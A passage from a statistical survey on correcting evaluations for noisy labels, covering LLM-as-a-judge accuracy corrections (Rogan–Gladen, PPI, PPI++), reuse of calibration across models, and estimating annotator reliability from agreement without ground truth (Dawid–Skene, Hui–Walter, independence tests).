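The formula works for other losses too. With 10% of labels wrong, a forecast of 0.9 had a better log loss against the labels than one of 0.99 for cases that were certainly positive. The corrected log loss averages 0.105 for the first forecast and 0.010 for the second, the same averages that true labels would give. But individual values vary a lot. For the forecast of 0.99, the corrected loss is −0.56 when the label is 1 and 5.18 when it is 0. An evaluator would need about 360 such cases for the gap between the two forecasts to reach twice its standard error.

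Because of this, the corrected loss means little for a single case. For the earlier patient with η(x) = 0.1, a positive label and a labeller whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the posterior expected loss of answering "positive" was 0.5, while the corrected loss is −0.125. The posterior expected loss averages over the true classes the patient might have, given the label, whereas the corrected loss is correct only on average over the labels the patient might have received, given the true class. But the corrected loss can be computed without η(x). Over all patients with these features, of whom 18% get a positive label, both losses average 0.9.

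Natarajan and colleagues designed the corrected loss for training and chose the flip rates in their experiments by cross-validation. This is reasonable for training a good classifier, but an evaluator needs the actual rates because incorrect rates make the corrected score wrong.

### Correcting the marks of a language-model judge

Much recent work on these corrections concerns language models that grade other language models. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers ask one model, the judge, to mark each of another model's answers as correct or incorrect. Each case is then an answer, with Y = 1 if it is correct and Ỹ = 1 if the judge accepts it. The share of true 1s, π, is the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. The judge rejects a share ρ1 of the correct answers and accepts a share ρ0 of the wrong ones.

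The judge accepts a share p of all answers, made up of correct ones it accepts rightly and wrong ones it accepts by mistake:

p = π(1 − ρ1) + (1 − π)ρ0 = ρ0 + Jπ

Solving for π gives

π = (p − ρ0) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It can be very sensitive to the flip rates when one class is rare. The first Danish radiologist flagged 3.54% of the women. Correcting this with the radiologist's actual flip rates gives 1.05%, the true share with cancer. Assuming a specificity of 97.5% instead of 97.1% would raise the estimate to 1.65%.

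*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this estimator for language-model judges. Its running example is a judge with specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.9, so J = 0.6 and p = 0.3 + 0.6π. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60% with this judge, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The raw score is correct only for a model that is right 75% of the time.

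When the flip rates come from a calibration set, the estimate inherits their sampling error. Let N be the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Then the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − π)² · ρ0(1 − ρ0)/n₀ + π² · ρ1(1 − ρ1)/n₁] / J²

Having the judge mark more answers costs little and shrinks the first term, but only more human labels can shrink the other two. Because the whole sum is divided by J², halving J quadruples the variance.

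Lee and colleagues checked the resulting 95% intervals in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration cases. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy where the raw score is right. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of calibration case adds more to the variance.

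For the same judge, they report that about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1. This figure applies when the judge accepts 30% of all answers, the same as the share of wrong answers it accepts. The corrected accuracy is then zero, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. (Their formula gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 cases split evenly, so the figure may mean 200 of each kind.) For a model that is right half the time, the formula gives a length of about 0.18 with 200 cases, and about 650 are needed to get below 0.1.

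An evaluator with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people marked correct. For a model that is right half the time, that gives an interval only 0.14 wide. Lee and colleagues show that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the supply of judged answers is unlimited, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than human labels alone only if both rates exceed 85.4%. When both are 90%, it is more precise for models with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%.

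### Correcting by the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use flip rates at all. They had in mind scientists with a few careful measurements and a large number of machine predictions. The method, known as PPI, measures how far the predictions are off on average where both are available, and subtracts that from the average prediction everywhere else. For a judge, it gives

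π̂ = (share accepted among the N judged answers) − (average of Ỹ − Y in the calibration set)

Suppose people have labelled 200 answers, of which 100 are correct. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones, or 60% in total, so it overestimates the share of correct answers by 10 points. If it accepts 63% of 10,000 other answers, the PPI estimate is 53%.

With n calibration cases, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

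1.96 · √[Var(Ỹ)/N + Var(Ỹ − Y)/n]

When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term, which is small if the judge is usually right. The method works for any kind of prediction error, including errors that depend on x, as long as the calibration cases and the other cases come from the same population. In a test on galaxy images, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 when using human labels alone.

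PPI can do worse than human labels alone if the predictions are poor, because subtracting a very noisy correction adds more uncertainty than the predictions remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ:

π̂ = (share correct in the calibration set) + λ · (share accepted among the judged answers − share accepted in the calibration set)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. If both sets come from the same population, the bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimated variance of the estimate. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the best λ is N/(N + n) times the amount by which the share of correct answers is higher among those it accepts than among those it rejects. In the example, 75% of the accepted answers and 12.5% of the rejected ones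 are correct, so λ is about 0.61 and the estimate is 51.8%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate when λ = 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.67, so the estimate is 50% + 1.67 × 3 points = 55%, the same as (0.63 − 0.30)/0.6.

### Rogan–Gladen or PPI?

The example now has four estimates of the model's accuracy: 50% from human labels alone, 51.8% from PPI++, 53% from PPI and 55% from Rogan–Gladen. They differ only in how much they adjust for the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the new answers (63%) and the calibration answers (60%).

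If the calibration answers are a random sample of the same population, the 3-point gap is probably due to chance, since the 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The estimate should therefore move only a little. But if the new answers come from a better model and the judge's error rates haven't changed, the gap is real. The judge's score rises by only 0.6 points for each point of true improvement, so a 3-point gap means a 5-point gain in accuracy.

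Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning make opposite recommendations for this reason. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the test population. They prove that in large samples PPI then has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than guessing, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach. The variance is a U-shaped function of λ with its minimum at or below λ = 1. PPI uses λ = 1, while Rogan–Gladen uses λ = 1/J, which is always above 1 for an imperfect judge, so Rogan–Gladen has the higher variance.

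The size of the difference depends on the judge. This table gives the approximate length of a 95% interval when half of the answers are correct, people have labelled 200 random answers, and the judge has marked a practically unlimited number:

| | Specificity 0.6, sensitivity 0.6 | Specificity 0.7, sensitivity 0.9 | Specificity 0.9, sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
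| Rogan–Gladen | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| PPI | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PPI++ | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used three pairs of models and two judges, and treated a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate had an average length of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The judges seem to have added nothing even with PPI++, since the standard formula would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 long from the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set alone.

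Lee and colleagues start from a different premise. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, but allow the share of correct answers to differ. They argue that this is common in practice, because people collect a calibration set once and keep it, while the answers to be judged arrive later and may come from better or worse models. With a calibration share of π_cal, the bias of an estimate with weight λ is

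(1 − λJ) · (π_cal − π)

This is zero only if the shares are equal or λ = 1/J. So the weight that makes Rogan–Gladen imprecise is also the only one that removes this bias. The next table gives the expected estimates for a model that is right 50% of the time, using Lee and colleagues' example judge and large samples:

| Share correct in the calibration set | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
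| PPI++ | 32% | 50% | 66% |
| PPI | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the population to future work, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other estimators can have lower variance when the population doesn't change. An evaluator who can draw the calibration set at random from the answers under evaluation should do so and use PPI++. Random sampling also protects against errors that depend on x, because a random sample contains easy and hard answers in the right proportions.

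Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the calibration set comes from elsewhere and there is good reason to think that the judge's error rates carry over. These rates can change even when the judge stays the same. For example, if a judge wrongly accepts long answers more often than short ones, and the new model writes longer answers, the judge's specificity falls. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers in such cases, which requires more human labels.

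Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues use both methods, switching to matrix inversion when the class shares change. They counted plankton in underwater images from 2014 using a classifier whose errors they had measured on images from 2013. Plankton made up a different share of the images in the two years, so they used the 2013 data to estimate the matrix of prediction rates for each true class, then inverted it.

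### Reusing one calibration for several models

The Rogan–Gladen correction appears to save a lot of work when there are many models to compare, because the evaluator could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's answers and use the same values for all the others. Fiedler tested this shortcut on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test.

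The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions, then used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest. Other versions, run for comparison, measured the error rates on answers from both models.

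| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.382 | 0.528 |
| **Accuracy of Gemma 3 minus accuracy of Qwen 2.5** | | |
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +0.149 | +0.137 |

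Gemma 3 was the better model by about 5 points, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both 95% intervals for the difference (−49.3 to −19.4 points and −34.1 to −11.7 points) excluded zero, so an evaluator would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

Both judges were much harsher on one model than on the other. They accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and at least 97% of Qwen's. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma 3 biases its estimated accuracy by

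[π · (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) · (difference in specificity)] / J

where the differences are Gemma 3's rates minus Qwen's, π is Gemma 3's accuracy and J is Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, this comes to about −0.46. The actual estimate for Gemma 3 was 0.244 when its true accuracy was 0.766, so the formula explains most of the error.

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and a shared calibration could not have corrected that. When both models are assumed to have the same flip rates, ρ0 cancels from the comparison, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Because J is positive, the sign of the difference stays the same. With Mistral Large, the correction made the difference 2.6 times as large and left its sign wrong.

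Separate calibrations avoided the confident mistake, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, for instance −0.635 to +0.528 with Mistral Large. PPI++ identified the correct winner with the same total number of human labels as the shared calibration, but it still overestimated the difference, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, the difference in J, and a confidence interval for that difference. For biology, the intervals were far from zero, which was a clear warning. But an interval that includes zero does not prove that a shared calibration is safe. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges. The two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9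 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both of these gaps excluded zero.

This check also reduces the saving, because measuring J for a new model requires human labels for that model's answers. PPI++ can use those labels too.

Reuse across tasks has similar problems when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) adjusted the stated probabilities of 13 judges to match the observed frequencies on one task, then applied the adjustment to another. They used eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They report a "harm rate" of 0.34 for a standard two-parameter adjustment carried over from the old task, and 0.09 for a one-parameter adjustment fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task. These figures are rough because each task had only 40 questions. Afrin and Shihab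 also prove that, without assumptions about how the tasks are related, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new task from unlabelled answers alone.

### Judges with bounded error rates

Sometimes an evaluator knows only that the error rates are within certain limits. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers, its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75. Putting the extreme values into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true accuracy from 42% to 58%. Running the judge on more answers won't narrow this range, but human labels can. Combining those labels with the limits may give a better estimate than either alone.

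Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this with constrained maximum likelihood. They estimate how often a model fails, so Y = 1 now marks a failure and π is the failure rate. They choose the values of π, ρ1 and ρ0 that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping ρ1 and ρ0 within set limits. The probability to be maximized is a product with one factor for each case. A labelled failure that the judge flags contributes π(1 − ρ1), and the other three combinations of label and verdict have similar formulas. A case with only the judge's verdict contributes the probability of that verdict, which is π(1 − ρ1) + (1 − π)ρ0 for a flag.

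Without the limits, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which Chen and colleagues show is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The limits can help because knowing the error rates can greatly reduce the standard error. For the judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, at a failure rate of 50% and with 200 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the standard error is about 2.8 points if the error rates have to be estimated and 0.8 points if they are known exactly. But assuming the wrong error rates causes a bias that more data won't remove. Here, assuming a specificity that is 2 points off would bias the estimate by about 1.6 points, twice the standard error with known error rates.

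Shen and colleagues set the limits for each rate from the human-labelled cases. They start by assuming that all values are equally likely, then compute a range that should contain the rate with 75% probability. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, the method restricts its sensitivity to between about 0.67 and 0.87. The range narrows as the number of labels grows.

In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a language model, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more human labels. One likely reason for the small gain is that the limits come from the same labels the likelihood uses, so they add no new information about the judge. The theory doesn't cover this double use of the data because it treats the assumed error rates as fixed in advance. Limits from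 an independent source, such as an earlier study of the same judge, could help more, but only if the judge's error rates haven't changed since.

Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately helped more, with reductions of up to about 30%. A judge's error rates often vary with its confidence, and a single pair of rates averages over that variation.

The limit on false alarms matters most when failures are rare, as they usually are for modern models. Shen and colleagues show that, for small errors, equal mistakes in the assumed false-alarm rate and the assumed sensitivity cause biases whose sizes are in the ratio (1 − π) to π, where π is the share of answers that are failures. If 2% of answers are failures, the mistake in the false-alarm rate causes 49 times as much bias as the mistake in sensitivity.

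## Estimating label reliability from several annotators, without ground truth

The corrections so far need either trusted labels or outside knowledge of the labeller's error rates. If several people label the same cases, an evaluator sometimes needs neither, because labellers' accuracy affects how often they agree. Two labellers who are usually right will agree more often than two who guess at random.

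### Three labellers

Suppose three people label the same two-class cases. The classes are equally common, each labeller is equally accurate on both, and their mistakes are independent given the true class. Labellers 1 and 2, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

When sensitivity and specificity both equal a, Youden's J is 2a − 1, and the equation simplifies to

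2 · agreement₁₂ − 1 = J₁J₂

Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then J₁J₂ = 0.48, J₁J₃ = 0.32 and J₂J₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only J₁:

J₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So J₁ = 0.8, which makes J₂ = 0.6 and J₃ = 0.4. The annotators' accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, computed without any true labels.

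J₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation. In that solution the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so every labeller is worse than chance. The agreement rates are the same because, with only two classes, two labellers who are both wrong give the same answer. More data won't rule this solution out, but assuming that one particular labeller is better than chance will.

Two labellers aren't enough to determine each one's accuracy, because J₁J₂ = 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. Even with three, the estimates are sensitive to sampling error. If labellers 2 and 3 agreed on 60% of cases instead of 62%, labeller 1's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 1.5 points, so a change of that size is quite likely.

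Three labellers also suffice when the classes aren't balanced and each labeller has a separate sensitivity and specificity. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain this by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities in the data. With R labellers there are 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each labeller and the share of items whose true label is 1. The labels on an item can form 2^R combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply 2^R − 1 independent numbers. Two labellers supply three numbers for five unknowns, three labellers supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, and four labellers supply fifteen numbers for nine unknowns.

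### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It allows any number of classes, with a share π_k for each class k and a separate noise matrix Tʳ for each labeller r. It assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent given the true class, and chooses the shares and matrices that make the observed labels most probable.

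This would be easy if the true classes were known, since the evaluator could just count each labeller's mistakes. It would also be easy to work out the probable classes if the matrices were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. For each case i, start with a probability p_ik for every class k, such as the share of labellers who chose k.
2. Set π_k to the average of p_ik over all cases.
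3. Estimate each entry Tʳ_kj. Add up p_ik over the cases that labeller r labelled j, then divide by the sum of p_ik over all the cases that r labelled.
4. Update the class probabilities with Bayes' rule: p_ik is proportional to π_k times the product, over labellers, of the probability that each would give their actual label if the class were k.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

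Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though it can stop at a local optimum. Starting from the labellers' votes usually keeps it from converging to the mirror solution, in which the classes are swapped.

The final p_ik are class probabilities given all the labels for that case, so they can serve as the weights in the expected loss.

Walter and Irwig fitted this model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs. Putting the estimated error rates into Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

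| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| Only reader 2 | 59 | 6% |
| Only reader 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only reader 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| All three | 34 | over 99.9% |

A majority vote would treat every man with a single positive reading as healthy. The model gives more weight to a positive reading from reader 1 or 3 than to one from reader 2, because it estimates that reader 2 raises false alarms about three times as often (3.5%, compared with 1.1% and 1.0%). The algorithm starts from the majority vote. Its first round gives a man flagged only by reader 1 a 10% probability of disease, which later rounds raise to 27%.

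Scored against the majority vote, the three readers have miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. The model's estimates are much higher, at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. If a man has thickening but only one reader sees it, the majority vote counts him as healthy and the other two readers as right. The model allows for such cases, but its estimates are imprecise because only about 90 of the men had thickening. The standard error for reader 1's miss rate is 11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 45%.

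More classes make this problem worse. Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Their model has to estimate 12 error rates per anaesthetist and three class shares, or 63 unknowns. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples.

If each case has only one label, reliability can't be estimated from how often annotators agree. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) instead train a classifier and estimate the annotators' noise matrices at the same time. Infinitely many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels equally well, so they choose the one in which the annotators are least accurate. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the labels perfectly and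 the annotators' average matrix has its largest entries on the diagonal.

### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show that two labellers can be enough if they label cases from two populations. They wanted to evaluate a new medical test against a standard test whose error rates were also unknown. Their method requires that:

- the disease is more common in one population than in the other;
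- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations;
- the two tests' errors are independent given whether the person has the disease;
- the standard test is known to be better than chance, which rules out the mirror solution.

One population gives three independent numbers for five unknowns. The second population gives three more but adds only one unknown, the share of people in it who have the disease, so there are six numbers for six unknowns.

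The tests' errors can be separated from the disease rates because those rates differ between the populations. If π_A and π_B are the shares of the two populations with the disease, the share testing positive differs between the populations by J₁(π_B − π_A) on test 1 and by J₂(π_B − π_A) on test 2. The ratio of these differences is J₁/J₂. The agreement between the tests within each population provides the remaining information needed. If π_A and π_B were equal, both differences would be zero and the second population would add no information.

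Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%.

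The close match is encouraging, although the culture results came from the same study as the sanatorium data and could not be used to check the false-alarm rates. Hui and Walter say that it is reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

Assuming equal error rates in both populations can also be a problem. Walter and Irwig describe a model of tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in which the miss rate falls as the disease becomes more common, because infections tend to be heavier and therefore easier to detect where more people are infected.

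### When labellers share mistakes

All these methods attribute agreement to accuracy. If two labellers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the methods overestimate their accuracy.

Suppose A and B are each right on 80% of 1,000 cases and C is right on 90%. The classes are balanced and the errors symmetric, as before. If A's and B's mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about 40 cases, but they have had the same training and are both wrong on 120. C's mistakes are independent of theirs. A and B then agree on 84% of cases, and C agrees with each of them on 74%. The three-labeller formula gives:

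| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 91% |
| B | 80% | 91% |
| C | 90% | 79% |

C, the best labeller, now looks like the worst because C often disagrees with A and B, who share mistakes. The class probabilities are also wrong. On the 180 cases where A and B agree and C disagrees, the model gives A and B's answer a probability of 97%, but that answer is right in 72 cases, or 40%.

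Walter and Irwig warn about this and note that it could have happened with the chest X-rays. Reader 2 may have been less accurate than the others, but the data would look similar if readers 1 and 3 shared errors. With three readers and seven unknowns, no information is left over to tell these explanations apart.

Labellers can make the same mistakes just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three people label 800 cases. On 512 easy cases they are always right, and on the other 288 they guess independently. Each is right on about 82% of the cases. Any two of them also agree on about 82%, but this gives J² = 0.64 and an estimated accuracy of 90%. All eight combinations of labels are expected exactly as often as they would be from three independent labellers with 90% accuracy, so the overestimate can't be detected from the labels alone.

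The same problem is a serious concern when language models do the labelling, because models trained on much the same text, or on one another's outputs, could easily make the same mistakes. If an evaluator counts two identical runs of one model as two labellers, the formula gives both an accuracy of 100%. A third labeller's estimated accuracy is then its rate of agreement with the duplicated model.

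Adding labellers doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. If a fifth of tumours are invisible on a mammogram, every reader will label those images healthy, and so will the model. Readers who catch 80% of the visible tumours will appear to have 80% sensitivity, when their true sensitivity is about 64%.

### Testing independence without true labels

Four or more labellers give more observed frequencies than unknowns, so an evaluator can check whether the independence model fits. If a fourth labeller on the 800 cases is also always right on the easy ones and guesses on the rest, the four should split two against two on about 108 cases. Independent labellers with 90% accuracy would split that way on only about 39, so the model clearly doesn't fit.

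That example is extreme, and Walter and Irwig caution that such tests may miss weaker dependence. A poor fit can also have other causes, such as labellers who improve with practice. Walter and Irwig mention a proposal to split the cases into more homogeneous groups when the fit is poor. This should reduce shared errors within each group, but it leaves fewer cases for testing each group.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, propose two other tests. The tests start from an exact algebraic solution for three independent classifiers. This solution takes the eight counts of label combinations and returns the share of true 1s and each classifier's accuracy on each class. As usual, there is also a mirror solution.

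The first test checks whether the square root in the solution is rational. The share of true 1s in a finite test set is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational square root means the classifiers' errors in that test set weren't independent. The earlier examples show a similar effect in the accuracies. For the independent labellers, J₁ was √0.64, or 0.8. For A and B, who shared mistakes, it was √0.68, which is irrational and so can't be right for a set of 1,000 cases.

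The test is too strict to be of much use. It detects any departure from zero correlation in the sample, and even independent labellers will have small correlations by chance. For example, if one label is changed in 1,000 cases from the three independent labellers, so that labeller 3 agrees with the others on one more case, the agreement rates become 74.0%, 66.1% and 62.1%, and J₁ becomes irrational. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers will nearly always have some correlation and that the test has limited practical use.

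Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues' second test needs four classifiers. The evaluator solves the equations for each of the four possible groups of three and compares the answers. Suppose a labeller D, with independent errors and 70% accuracy, joins A, B and C. Solving for A, B and C gives A an accuracy of 91%, but solving for A, C and D gives 80%. The disagreement shows that some errors are dependent. Conversely, they conjecture that if all four groups give the same answers, the errors have no correlations between pairs or trios. They report supporting experiments on public datasets but have no proof for classifiers.

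The conjecture as stated can't be true for every set of classifiers. The four labellers who guess on hard cases are a counterexample if their guesses are spread evenly over all the combinations. Each group of three then has the same counts, so all four groups give an accuracy of 90%, although the true figure is 82% and the errors are correlated. The square-root test doesn't detect the correlation either. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that equally accurate and equally correlated classifiers can be an exception to that test. Disagreement between the groups is therefore good evidence of dependence, but agreement doesn't rule it out. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues hope to use small disagreements to estimate how large the correlations are, but haven't worked out how.

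### Treating the classifier as one more labeller

The same mathematics applies whether a person or a classifier produces the labels, so an evaluator can estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from their answers alone. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010) does this when the evaluator already knows how common each class is, for example from disease statistics.

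If the proportion of each class is known, even a single classifier's accuracy can be estimated without labels, provided it is equally accurate on both classes. Suppose 75% of cases are true 1s and the classifier answers 1 on 65% of them all. If its accuracy is a, then 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.65, so a = 0.8. This method fails when the classes are equally common, because a classifier of any accuracy then answers 1 half the time.

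The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the classifier is equally accurate on both classes. A classifier with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 90% would also predict 1 on 65% of these cases, but its accuracy would be 85%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 60% would produce the same 65% with an accuracy of 70%. Donmez and colleagues show that the evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately by using two populations with different known class shares, much as in Hui and Walter's method.

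Maximum likelihood can estimate the accuracies of several classifiers together, under the assumption that their errors are independent. One test used five classifiers trained on separate components of an artificial dataset. The estimates were off by less than 4 percentage points on average when the classifiers were 82% to 88% accurate, and by about 13 points when they were 66% to 79% accurate.

Another experiment involved Amazon product reviews, of which 75% were positive. Donmez and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 reviews of one kind of product and estimated their error rates on other kinds. The average errors in those estimates were:

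| Reviews tested | Training error as the estimate | Each classifier separately | All classifiers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 22 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| DVDs | 23 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Kitchen appliances | 26 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| Electronics | 30 points | 6 points | 8 points |

Estimating the classifiers together gave worse results than estimating each one separately for every kind of product, although it should have been more precise. Donmez and colleagues attribute the worse results to dependent errors. Separate estimation avoids this problem because it doesn't use agreement between classifiers, but it relies entirely on the known class shares.

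Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tested a version that doesn't need the class shares. They used ten classifiers that research teams had submitted to a 2011 TREC competition on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. The classifiers had labelled 16,758 examples. Jung and Lease estimated the classifiers' scores from these labels alone, then compared the estimates with scores based on 1,000 expert judgements.

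One method used EM to infer a single answer key containing the most likely label for each example, rather than a probability. Another built 1,000 random answer keys by copying each label from a randomly chosen classifier, then averaged each classifier's scores across the keys. For comparison, the classifiers were also scored against labels from crowd workers.

| Correlation with expert-based results | EM | Random answer keys | Crowd labels |
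|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scores | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Specificity, scores | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Specificity, ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The high correlations for accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single outlier can produce a high correlation by itself. One classifier was only 37% accurate, while the others were between 53% and 70%. That classifier's specificity was not unusual, and the correlation for specificity was much lower. A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates were right, since it would be the same if every estimate were ten points too high.

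The classifiers probably shared many errors too, because the competition asked all the teams to combine labels from crowd workers. EM's answer key matched the experts on 69.2% of examples, slightly less than the best single classifier did. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, a good combination of all ten should have been right on more than 80% of examples.

### Systems more accurate than their raters

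Agreement-based methods can also evaluate a system that is more accurate than any of the people rating the cases. Lehner's *Testing the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings* describes one such method. The evaluator estimates the experts' accuracy from their agreement with each other, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for every case. The evaluator then groups the cases by the probability of their most likely class, and estimates the system's accuracy from how often it agrees with that class in each group.

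A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the classes are balanced and three independent experts are each right 80% of the time. When all three agree, they are right with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. A system with 95% accuracy and independent errors would agree with them on 93.6% of these cases. When the experts split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the system would agree with it 77% of the time. Using the earlier formula for independent errors to correct either agreement rate for the experts' mistakes recovers the system's 95% accuracy.

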